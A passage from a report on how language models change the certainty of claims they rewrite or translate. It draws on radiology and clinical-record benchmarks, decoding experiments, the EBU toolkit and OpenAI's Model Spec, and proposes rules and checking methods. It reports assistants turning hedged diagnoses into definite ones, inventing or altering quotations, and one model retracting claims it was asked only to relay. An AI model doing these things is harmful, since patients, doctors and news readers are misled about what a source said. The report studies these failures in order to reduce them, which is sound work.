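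In one of these chains, "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning fluid around the lungs, became "may be present" and then "are present". The change from "could" to "may" looks harmless enough that a judge who saw only those two versions might not count it. After the change to "are", nothing in the text shows that the radiologist was unsure, so there is no basis for restoring the doubt in the next paraphrase. The researchers' plots of individual sentences fit this pattern. Radiology sentences that had become more certain than the original rarely went back, whereas weakened sentences were more likely to end up stronger than the original.

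The radiology sentences also started with more doubt, at 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. This may explain why they kept changing for longer, but the two sets differ in many other ways. Mohamed and colleagues found a similar one-way loss of facts in their chains of translations.

### Uncertain diagnoses in clinical records

A doctor may order another scan after reading "possible pneumonia" but start treatment after reading "pneumonia". Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a benchmark to measure this kind of change in certainty in whole medical documents. They used a rule-based program to find 9,184 conditions in 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, along with the words that showed how certain the doctor was about each.

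They sorted these words into five levels:

- The condition is absent ("no evidence of").
- It is probably present ("likely").
- It is possibly present ("may represent").
- The doctor can't tell ("unclear").
- The doctor only mentions it as something to check ("rule out").

Three models then rewrote every document twice, once as a short summary for the next doctor and once in plain language for the patient.

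The target retained rate is the share of conditions that still appear in the new text. The other four measures cover only those conditions. The uncertainty retained rate is the share stated with the same certainty as before, and the certainty assertion rate is the share now stated as definite, without the doctor's qualification. The partial certainty rate is the share stated with more certainty than before but not as definite, and the over-hedging rate is the share stated with less.

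The table gives the three main measures as percentages, for a basic prompt that didn't mention uncertainty.

| Model and task | Condition retained | Level retained | Made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55.3 | 43.3 | 41.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain language | 32.8 | 33.6 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50.0 | 45.6 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain language | 46.5 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
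| GPT-OSS 120B, summary | 53.4 | 44.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, plain language | 48.1 | 37.8 | 42.8 |

Claude's plain-language versions kept about 33 of every 100 conditions in the original documents. Of those 33, 11 kept their original level of certainty and 15 became definite. Smaller shifts towards certainty made up 3.8% to 6.1%, and over-hedging was rare, at 1.3% to 2.2%.

Mohamed and colleagues used the program BERTScore to compare meaning, and it scored these rewrites at 82% to 85%. A hospital that relied on it would have little warning that so many of the diagnoses had changed.

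The size of the problem is less certain than it appears from the table. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of the extracted pairs and found only 82% correct. The word lists also overlap, since "possible" and "could be" are in both the list for conditions that may be present and the list for conditions to check.

A bigger concern is that the paper explains how the researchers found each condition in the rewritten text, but not how they decided its new certainty level. If a program looked for the same lists of words, it would miss many plain-language equivalents. "The scan did not show pneumonia" contains none of the listed phrases for an absent condition, so the program might record it as a definite statement that the patient has pneumonia. Absent conditions make up 35% of the benchmark, so such errors could matter a great deal. They would also make plain-language versions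 look worse than summaries. The four measures for retained conditions also leave out about 8% to 16% of them.

The gap between 40% made definite and about 2% over-hedged is still very wide, and the radiology results of Belem and colleagues mostly agree, so the direction of the change is more believable than the exact rate.

### Why models change the certainty

A model might strengthen claims that match its beliefs and weaken those that conflict with them. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking models how far they agreed with each scientific finding. The correlation between agreement and how much stronger a claim became was about −0.1, so belief explains almost none of the change, at least for these findings and for beliefs measured by asking models.

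Genre habits are a more promising explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed how certain a claim sounded in 48% of cases when paraphrasing and 75% when writing in news style. Its rewrites often began with phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", even where the original had only "provide evidence". GPT-5.4 nano, which tended to keep the original's "We find" and its verbs, changed far fewer sentences. But genre can't be the whole cause, since plain paraphrases of scientific findings also changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases.

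Another possible cause is training on people's preferences between answers, which Peters and Chin-Yee also suspected of encouraging overgeneralization. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, which found that models began to favour confident phrases after this kind of training, and that the human raters had penalized expressions of uncertainty. That study tested answers to questions, not rewriting. Nobody appears to have tested the explanation directly by comparing how a model rewrites the same sentences before and after preference training.

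Training doesn't always push models towards confidence either. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model that Liao and colleagues tested, hedged and retracted most, and they couldn't tell which part of its training was responsible. Its caution depends heavily on the request, since it added no unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph.

Models probably don't change the certainty of claims mainly because they fail to recognize uncertainty. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a short passage was, it gave the right level 78.4% of the time, and some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark's labels. When rewriting, the same model kept the level for fewer than half of the retained conditions. It was worst at telling "possible" from neighbouring levels such as "probable". Trouble with such fine distinctions may contribute, but it can't explain why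 hedges disappear altogether.

### Why a low temperature made certainty worse

In their main experiment, Belem and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, at which a model picks each word partly at random. They then repeated the scientific tasks with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word. Certainty distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made claims sound more certain.

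This seems to conflict with earlier results. Mohamed and colleagues found that translation chains lost fewer facts at low temperatures, which they attributed to the model choosing fewer unusual words. Perez and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B rephrased texts, a higher temperature moved them more strongly towards the model's usual style, though this did not happen when it continued texts.

The likely explanation is that greedy decoding removes random errors but turns a mild preference into a fixed rule. Suppose a model translating the lorry story gives "lorry driver" a probability of 95% and "bus" 5%. With random choice, it gets the fact wrong in one of 20 attempts on average, and with greedy decoding it never does. Now suppose the same model is rewriting "may reduce pain" and gives "reduces" a probability of 60% and "may reduce" 40%. It keeps the hedge in an average of 40 out of 100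 similar sentences with random choice, but in none with greedy decoding.

If the hedged wording were always the most likely, greedy decoding would keep the hedge every time. The observed rise in distortion therefore suggests that in many sentences the stronger wording is the most likely.

Research on machine translation has found the same effect with other words. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) compared random choice with beam search, a method that looks for the most likely sentence as a whole. In German-to-English translations, random choice produced "she" in 35% of the cases where it was correct, and beam search in only 4%. Beam search often replaced "she" with a male pronoun, but never did the reverse. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) found that beam search also favours the most common sentence structures. The effect was largest for structures that appeared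 about 40% to 50% of the time under random choice, where a small preference can lead beam search to choose the same structure every time.

Neither study looked at hedges, and the explanation doesn't fit every result. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 made summaries much less likely to broaden a claim, although broadening is also a systematic bias. Perhaps the verb tense a model finds most likely usually matches the original, while the level of certainty it finds most likely doesn't. Someone could test this directly by recording the probabilities a model gives to "may reduce" and "reduces" as it rewrites a sentence.

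### Asking a model to keep the certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for scientific findings, one after another. These told the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average share of changed paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and that of changed news-style rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%.

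The requests to preserve the meaning and avoid hallucination reduced changes in both directions but left the tilt towards certainty in place. Adding the request about certainty removed most of that tilt. In paraphrases, all three requests together cut the strengthened share from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the weakened share fell only from about 24% to 21%.

Even with this prompt, about four in ten rewritten sentences sounded either more certain or less certain than the originals. An exaggerated claim about one drug doesn't make up for an understated claim about another, but the two can cancel out in an average, so a publisher who checked only the average certainty might conclude that the prompt had solved the problem.

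In a longer prompt, Du and colleagues told the models to use only the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The share of conditions that kept their level rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, reaching 62.5% at best, with the larger gains in summaries for doctors. Over-hedging stayed at about 2% or less, even though the prompt only forbade making statements more definite.

Asking for accuracy is less reliable. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, it made most models broaden more claims. When Liao and colleagues asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph without mentioning a reviewer, GPT-6 Astra retracted claims as often as it did when preparing for peer review. The request seems to have led the model to judge the claims instead of just reporting them.

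## Rules and methods for relaying a claim faithfully

In an invented example, a French doctor says, "Le traitement semble avoir aidé treize patients" ("The treatment seems to have helped 13 patients"). On a poor recording, "treize" (13) sounds a lot like "seize" (16), so a translation model may not reliably distinguish the two. The doctor is sure of the number because she counted the patients. She says "semble" ("seems") because she is unsure whether the treatment is what helped them.

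If the model writes, "The treatment may have helped about 13 to 16 patients", English readers will think the doctor doesn't know how many of her patients got better. They can't distinguish her doubt about whether the treatment worked from the uncertainty about which number she said. A translator's note separates the two: "The treatment seems to have helped 13 patients. [Translator's note: The recording is unclear. The number may be 16.]"

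The note also shows readers what they can do about each doubt. A journalist could settle the number by asking the doctor, but would have no reason to ask after reading only "about 13 to 16". To learn whether the treatment works, the journalist might have to wait years for a trial.

### Five rules and where they fall short

Anyone who translates or summarizes a claim could follow these rules:

- Keep the speaker's hedge at the same strength.
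- Keep the speaker, date and place with the claim.
- Put quotation marks only around words that appear in the original.
- Print the original beside a translated quotation.
- Tell readers when part of the meaning remains unclear.

A translation or summary should keep each hedge at its original strength. "Appears to reduce" shouldn't become "reduces", which is too strong, or "might conceivably reduce", which is too weak. Any objection from the model to the speaker's claim belongs in a separate comment.

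Preserving how sure the speaker was matters more than preserving the number of hedges. A summary can use one hedge for several claims, as in "Early results suggest that the drug reduces pain and improves sleep", if the speaker was about equally unsure of each. The rule is easy to apply when a summary removes a hedge entirely, but hard to apply when it swaps one for a similar word, such as "likely" for "probably", because people disagree so much about what each word means.

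The EBU's toolkit gives examples of AI assistants omitting or changing a claim's speaker, date or place. Copilot told Radio-Canada that American tariffs were equivalent to those of the country's trading partners, without saying that this was the White House's claim and that several economists had refuted it. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC page from 2006. Writing "in 2006" would have exposed the mistake. ChatGPT reported seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", but the figure was for the UK alone.

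Naming a source isn't always enough. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on President Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance. It also wrote "According to RTBF" when citing articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies. A short summary can't list every publisher a claim has passed through, so the most useful name to keep is that of whoever made the claim, because that person or organization has the evidence.

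The rule about quotation marks is the easiest to automate, because a program can search the source for the exact words. A search of Poilievre's speech for "turncoats" would have caught the *Times*'s mistake. The same check would have caught Perplexity misquoting the European Parliament on Türkiye. The Parliament had stated that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity changed the ending to "remain unmet", which turned a statement about the EU's position into one about Türkiye's record.

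But a program that searches a French speech for an English quotation won't find it. The EBU's standard is that a quotation should "match exactly the words used in the cited source", which no translated quotation can do, and the toolkit has no separate standard for translations. A workable one would allow quotation marks around a close, phrase-by-phrase translation of words the speaker said together, but not around a translated summary. Someone who knows both languages, or a model, would have to check each quotation against the original.

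Printing the original wording alongside a translated quotation lets readers check it against the source. The toolkit does this when it describes an answer in which Gemini apparently invented a quotation calling Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, "Putin's bridgehead in the EU". It includes the German words from Gemini's answer, "Brückenkopf Putins in der EU", in brackets after the English. A reader who knows no German can still search the cited article for that phrase and find that it isn't there.

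Showing the original wording alongside a quotation takes up space, and it doesn't protect paraphrases. When the Spanish broadcaster RTVE asked about Marine Le Pen, ChatGPT wrote that her likely replacement, Jordan Bardella, lacked "experience". The source suggested that he lacked preparation, and RTVE's evaluator called the difference "a very relevant nuance". If ChatGPT's word was a paraphrase, a rule about quotations would not have required it to show the source's wording.

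Finally, a note about an unclear passage should identify the words in question and give the possible readings. NHK's general warnings about automatic translation did neither. But notes on every minor ambiguity would make the translation hard to read, so the translator should save them for cases that could affect what a reader believes or does.

Notes are also easy to lose, because models often drop hedges when they summarize, and a note in brackets is even easier to cut. If a note probably won't survive, or a headline or subtitle has no room for one, the translator can choose words that are true on either reading. "The treatment seems to have helped more than a dozen patients" is correct whether the number is 13 or 16. It is less precise than what the doctor said, but it doesn't suggest she was unsure. In the Saint-Denis story, the summarizer could have avoided its worst mistake by leaving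 out "near Paris".

### When the same hedge means something different

Keeping every hedge can also misrepresent a speaker, because languages use hedges differently. A Japanese scientist may end a sentence with "to kangaerarete imasu", literally "is thought", as a matter of academic style, even if she is fairly sure of her result. A word-for-word translation, such as "It is thought that the vaccine works", could make her sound less certain than she is to English readers, who might also assume that she was reporting other people's opinion.

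One method is to choose the English hedge that makes English readers' estimate of the speaker's confidence as close as possible to the estimate Japanese readers would make from the original. Suppose Japanese readers take a scientist's hedge to mean that she is 80% confident in her claim. If English readers would infer 60% from "it is thought that", 82% from "very probably" and 97% from "certainly", the translator would choose "very probably".

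This is a better aim than matching words, but it requires evidence about how people read each hedge. Terranova and colleagues collected some, but from only about ten people per language, who were judging an AI's answers rather than a scientist's claims. Without good evidence, a translator who replaces "it is thought" with "very probably" may just be guessing, and a model's guesses could easily make claims sound more certain. It is safer for the translator to use a hedge of similar strength by default and change it only when there is a known difference between the languages.

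A translation should convey how sure the speaker is and let readers decide how much to trust her. Japanese readers may rely on a hedged statement more than English readers do, even when they don't think the speaker is more certain. A translator who strengthened the English to win the same trust would be persuading readers on the speaker's behalf.

Readers expect a direct quotation to keep the speaker's own phrasing, so a close translation with the Japanese original beside it is better. A paraphrase leaves more freedom to choose a natural English equivalent.

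### What OpenAI and the EBU ask of models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, says that a model translating or reformatting a text should not change anything the user or developer didn't ask it to change. Another passage also counts summarizing and paraphrasing as such "transformations".

OpenAI illustrates the rule with an example in which a developer asks a model to add type labels to a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function starts its search from zero, so it wrongly returns zero if every number in the list is positive. The model should add the labels and leave the bug alone, whether the output is for another program or for a user in a chat. In a chat, it should also tell the user about the bug.

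By the same reasoning, a model should translate an exaggerated claim as it stands rather than quietly correct it. In a chat, the model may also warn the user about the exaggeration. The rule is less clear when a user asks for a finding to be rewritten in news style, since many journalists use firm wording. The better reading is that the model should keep the hedge, because the user asked to change the style, not how certain the finding is.

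When a developer asks for "just the translation", OpenAI wants the model to add no comment. This makes sense for a program that would otherwise display "Sure, here's your translation!" as a subtitle. But it also rules out a translator's note, and developers of automatic subtitles and news feeds are likely to make this kind of request.

A developer can solve this by giving the model a separate place for notes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a coding assistant has a separate function for asking questions, so they don't get mixed up with its answers. A subtitle program could have a similar field for unclear words, which an editor would see even if viewers didn't. In another example, a model translates code from Python to JavaScript and adds a comment about the environment it expects the code to run in. The comment stays with the code without changing what the code does, just as a translator's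 note should stay with a text without changing its meaning.

OpenAI's advice on uncertainty mostly concerns a model's own knowledge, and some of it would cause errors in a translation. Under this advice, a model that is unsure of a number should use a word such as "about" or "around" and leave out inessential details it is unsure of. This is sensible when the model is answering a question itself, but in the translation of the French doctor it would produce "about 13 patients", and in the Saint-Denis story it could lead the model to delete "La Réunion".

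The *Model Spec* partly resolves this conflict by ranking its instructions. The translation rule ranks above the advice to use "about", so the model should leave the number unchanged. The instruction to omit uncertain details has the same rank as the translation rule. The translation rule presumably applies because it is more specific, but OpenAI doesn't discuss this case.

Two other examples in the *Model Spec* are closer to what a careful translator would do. In the first, a user asks about colleges in Rochester. The model assumes the user means the city in New York, states this assumption and invites a correction. The model could treat "Saint-Denis" the same way. In the second, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model mentions reports of a possible reason and adds that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI labels an answer a violation if it states the reason as fact.

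These rules are from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly concerning teenagers and false or unsupported premises. The August edition has a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither summary of changes mentions translation, so the rule is probably much the same.

Models don't always follow the document. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover all kinds of behaviour and don't measure how well a model translates. When Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite scientific findings in news style, it changed the certainty of 46% of them.

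Under the EBU's toolkit, an AI assistant should instead convey the certainty "that is warranted" about a statement, even if the speaker expressed more or less. Suppose a minister says a tax cut will definitely pay for itself, and most economists doubt it. A faithful translation keeps "definitely", but an assistant that gives the claim in its own voice should express doubt. The assistant can do both by attributing the claim: "The minister said that the tax cut would definitely pay for itself, but most economists doubt it."

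The toolkit is a guide to judging AI assistants, not a translation policy for newsrooms. Cyca cites a *New York Times* policy that requires generative AI to start from information the paper's journalists have vetted. This policy would help with translation if editors treated the original speech as the vetted information. An AI-generated English transcript of a French speech wouldn't qualify until somebody had compared it with the recording.

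### Marking doubt before translation

Asking a model to preserve certainty helps, but in the tests by Belem and colleagues, about four in ten findings still changed. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that don't depend on the model following an instruction.

An early project labelled the doubt in a text so that translation software could take account of it. In 2009, researchers at a summer programme at Johns Hopkins University built an Urdu-to-English system that tracked negation and modality, the part of meaning that words like "may", "must" and "can" express. *Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT* (Baker, Bloodgood and colleagues, 2012) describes three kinds of label. A trigger is a word that expresses modality or negation, a target is the action it applies to, and a holder is the person whose belief, wish or ability is being expressed. In "we can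 not hand over Dr. Khan", the triggers are "can" and "not", the target is "hand", and the holder is "we".

The system learned from about 202,000 lines of Urdu text with English translations. A program first labelled the English half, and about 86% of its labels were correct. The researchers then added the labels to grammar diagrams of the English sentences and matched the English phrases with the Urdu ones. From these pairs, the software learned translation rules that included the labels. For example, a rule for a phrase meaning "not able to" could apply only where the rest of the sentence allowed it. The researchers did not run the labelling program on the incoming Urdu, although the finished rules could produce labels for it as a by-product.

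The labels improved the translations slightly, and labels for grammar and names improved them further. All the labels together gave the best results then reported on a standard Urdu-English test. But Baker and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, so the scores can't show how many hedges the translations kept.

The project also showed that an older system deleted every word it hadn't seen in training, including names such as "Nagaland" and "Nagas". In the translation of one article, these deletions left several claims without a stated source.

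Today's language models work very differently, so we can't predict from these results how much labels would help them. The same information could still be useful in a prompt. Before translating the Saint-Denis sentence, a model could list the research team as the holder, the conditional ending of "réduirait" as the trigger, and the reduction in severe cases as the target. It would then have to interpret the conditional before writing any English, which might prevent the misleading "would reduce".

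### Checking each claim against its source

Another approach is to let the model write freely and reject any version that changes the claim. It could work like this:

1. A program splits the source and the rewrite into single claims and pairs them up.
2. A model judge compares the certainty, attribution and scope of each pair.
3. If the judge finds a difference, the writing model tries again, with a description of the mistake.
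4. After several failures, the program uses the source's own wording or asks a person.

A claim in the rewrite that has no match in the source is an addition and should fail, as "near Paris" would. A claim that appears only in the source is less of a problem, because summaries have to leave things out. The judge should always have the original source, because comparing a rewrite only with the previous version could miss a gradual change, like the radiology sentence that went from "could be" to "may be" to "are".

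Belem and colleagues' judge found most of the deliberate changes in certainty in their trial but raised some false alarms. In this system, a false alarm would usually lead only to another attempt. But the changes that models make by accident are often subtler than those in the trial, and both texts were in English. The researchers also used the judge to measure changes, so their results don't show whether a second attempt would be better.

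Checking a translated claim requires a judge that works in more than one language. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, tested a checklist-based way to build one. A model first lists general qualities a faithful text should have, such as accuracy, consistency and correct attribution, and writes specific questions about each. A judge then scores a text from one to ten on each question, and the program averages the scores for each quality. A small neural network turns these averages into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. The researchers train the network only on English examples, then use it for other languages.

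One test used summaries of BBC news articles. The table compares how well Qwen3 235B judged them using the checklist with how well it did when simply asked whether a summary was faithful. Each score is the average of the percentage of faithful summaries and the percentage of unfaithful ones that the model classified correctly, so guessing would score about 50.

| Language | Simple question | Checklist |
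|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.9 | 85.5 |
| French | 74.3 | 82.4 |
| Swahili | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| Thai | 72.6 | 75.1 |
| Arabic | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| Hindi | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| Burmese | 70.2 | 67.7 |
| Amharic | 54.7 | 64.7 |
| Average | 70.1 | 74.9 |

The checklist helped in every language except Burmese, but a judge with a score of 75 would still miss many errors. Suppose it classifies 75% of both faithful and unfaithful texts correctly, and 400 of 1,000 rewrites have changed the claim. It would accept 100 of those 400 and 450 of the 600 faithful ones, so about 18% of the accepted rewrites would be wrong. This is less than half the original 40%, but a news organization would still need to check the accepted rewrites before publishing them.

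These summaries relayed claims, so the test is more relevant than a question-and-answer test. But the articles and their summaries were in the same language, and the judge gave each summary a single verdict. The scores therefore don't show how often the judge would detect a missing hedge, or how well it would compare a French speech with an English report.

Averaging a summary's scores could hide a missing hedge. If a summary scored 2 out of 10 on a question about certainty and 10 on each of four other questions measuring the same quality, its average would be 8.4. A checklist for experts' claims should therefore test certainty and attribution separately, and require a text to pass both.

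### Training a model to hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to use hedges that match how consistent their own answers are. The method works in five steps:

1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. A program splits each answer into separate claims, although the researchers skipped this step for the short answers in their training data.
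3. Another program checks how often the other answers contradict a claim. The model's confidence is 1 minus that rate.
4. A table converts the confidence into a hedge, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 and "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70.
5. A second model works the hedge into the answer, or a program adds a sentence such as "It is likely."

For example, if seven of ten answers name the same film director and three name other directors, each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine. The confidence is 6/9, or about 0.67, so the hedge is "likely". The researchers then trained the original model on the hedged answers to teach it to produce them in one attempt.

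Each answer's score is 1 minus the average difference, across its claims, between how decisive a claim sounds and how confident the model is in it. Averaging these scores over different levels of confidence gives a final score, where 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means that the hedges had no relation to the model's confidence. Three small models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training. After training, they scored 0.71 to 0.79 if the hedges in their training data were worked into the answers, and 0.59 to 0.73 if the hedges were in added sentences. Asking an untrained model to express its uncertainty raised the score to only 0.55 to 0.59. In the largest model, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

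The trained models may have had an advantage, because the researchers took both the hedges for training and the scale for scoring from the same study of how people interpret such phrases. More importantly for translation, they tested the models only on answering questions, where what matters is the model's own doubt. When a model relays somebody else's claim, the method could reward it for mistakenly expressing its own doubt instead of that person's.

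Suppose a speaker says, "Honey probably never spoils", which sounds 70% certain, and the model writes, "Honey never spoils", which sounds 100% certain (D). If the model has always given the same answer to questions about honey, its own confidence (C) is also 100%. The difference between D and C is zero, so the rewrite gets a perfect score even though it dropped the speaker's "probably".

Researchers could adapt the method by replacing the model's confidence with the certainty of the source. The rewrite about honey would then score 1 − |1.0 − 0.7|, or 0.7, and "Honey probably never spoils" would score 1. They could have a model write several versions of each claim and train it on the highest-scoring ones. For translation, they would need a scale of certainty for each language, because the table Eikema and colleagues used is for English phrases.

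The original measure of confidence would still be useful. If a model translates the French doctor's sentence ten times and writes "13" in seven versions and "16" in three, the disagreement shows that the number is unclear, and a translator's note should say so. Agreement wouldn't prove the translation right, though, since a model could mistake La Réunion for a meeting all ten times.

### The Saint-Denis report, corrected

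The summary of the Saint-Denis story was, "Researchers in Saint-Denis, near Paris, report that a vaccine reduces severe cases by about 30%." To satisfy the rule about speakers and dates, suppose that the researcher's name is Anne Payet and that she spoke on 3 March. A faithful summary could then be:

> A vaccine appears to reduce severe cases by about 30%, researcher Anne Payet said on 3 March, citing her team's first measurements at Saint-Denis, on Réunion.

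This has 26 words, 11 more than the original summary. It contains no quotation, so it doesn't need the French. Printing Payet's whole sentence beside a translation would add another 17 words.

If the translator had only the transcript and couldn't tell whether "la réunion" meant the island or a meeting, the summary should end at "Saint-Denis". The translator could add, "[Translator's note: 'La réunion' may mean the island or a meeting.]" That version has 35 words, more than twice as many as the original, so it is worth finding out what Payet meant before publishing.

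The headline needs much less extra space. The original, "Vaccine cuts severe cases by 30%, according to researchers near Paris", has 11 words, and "Vaccine appears to cut severe cases by about 30%, says Réunion team" has 12. The new version still omits that these are the team's first measurements, so readers would have to learn that from the summary.
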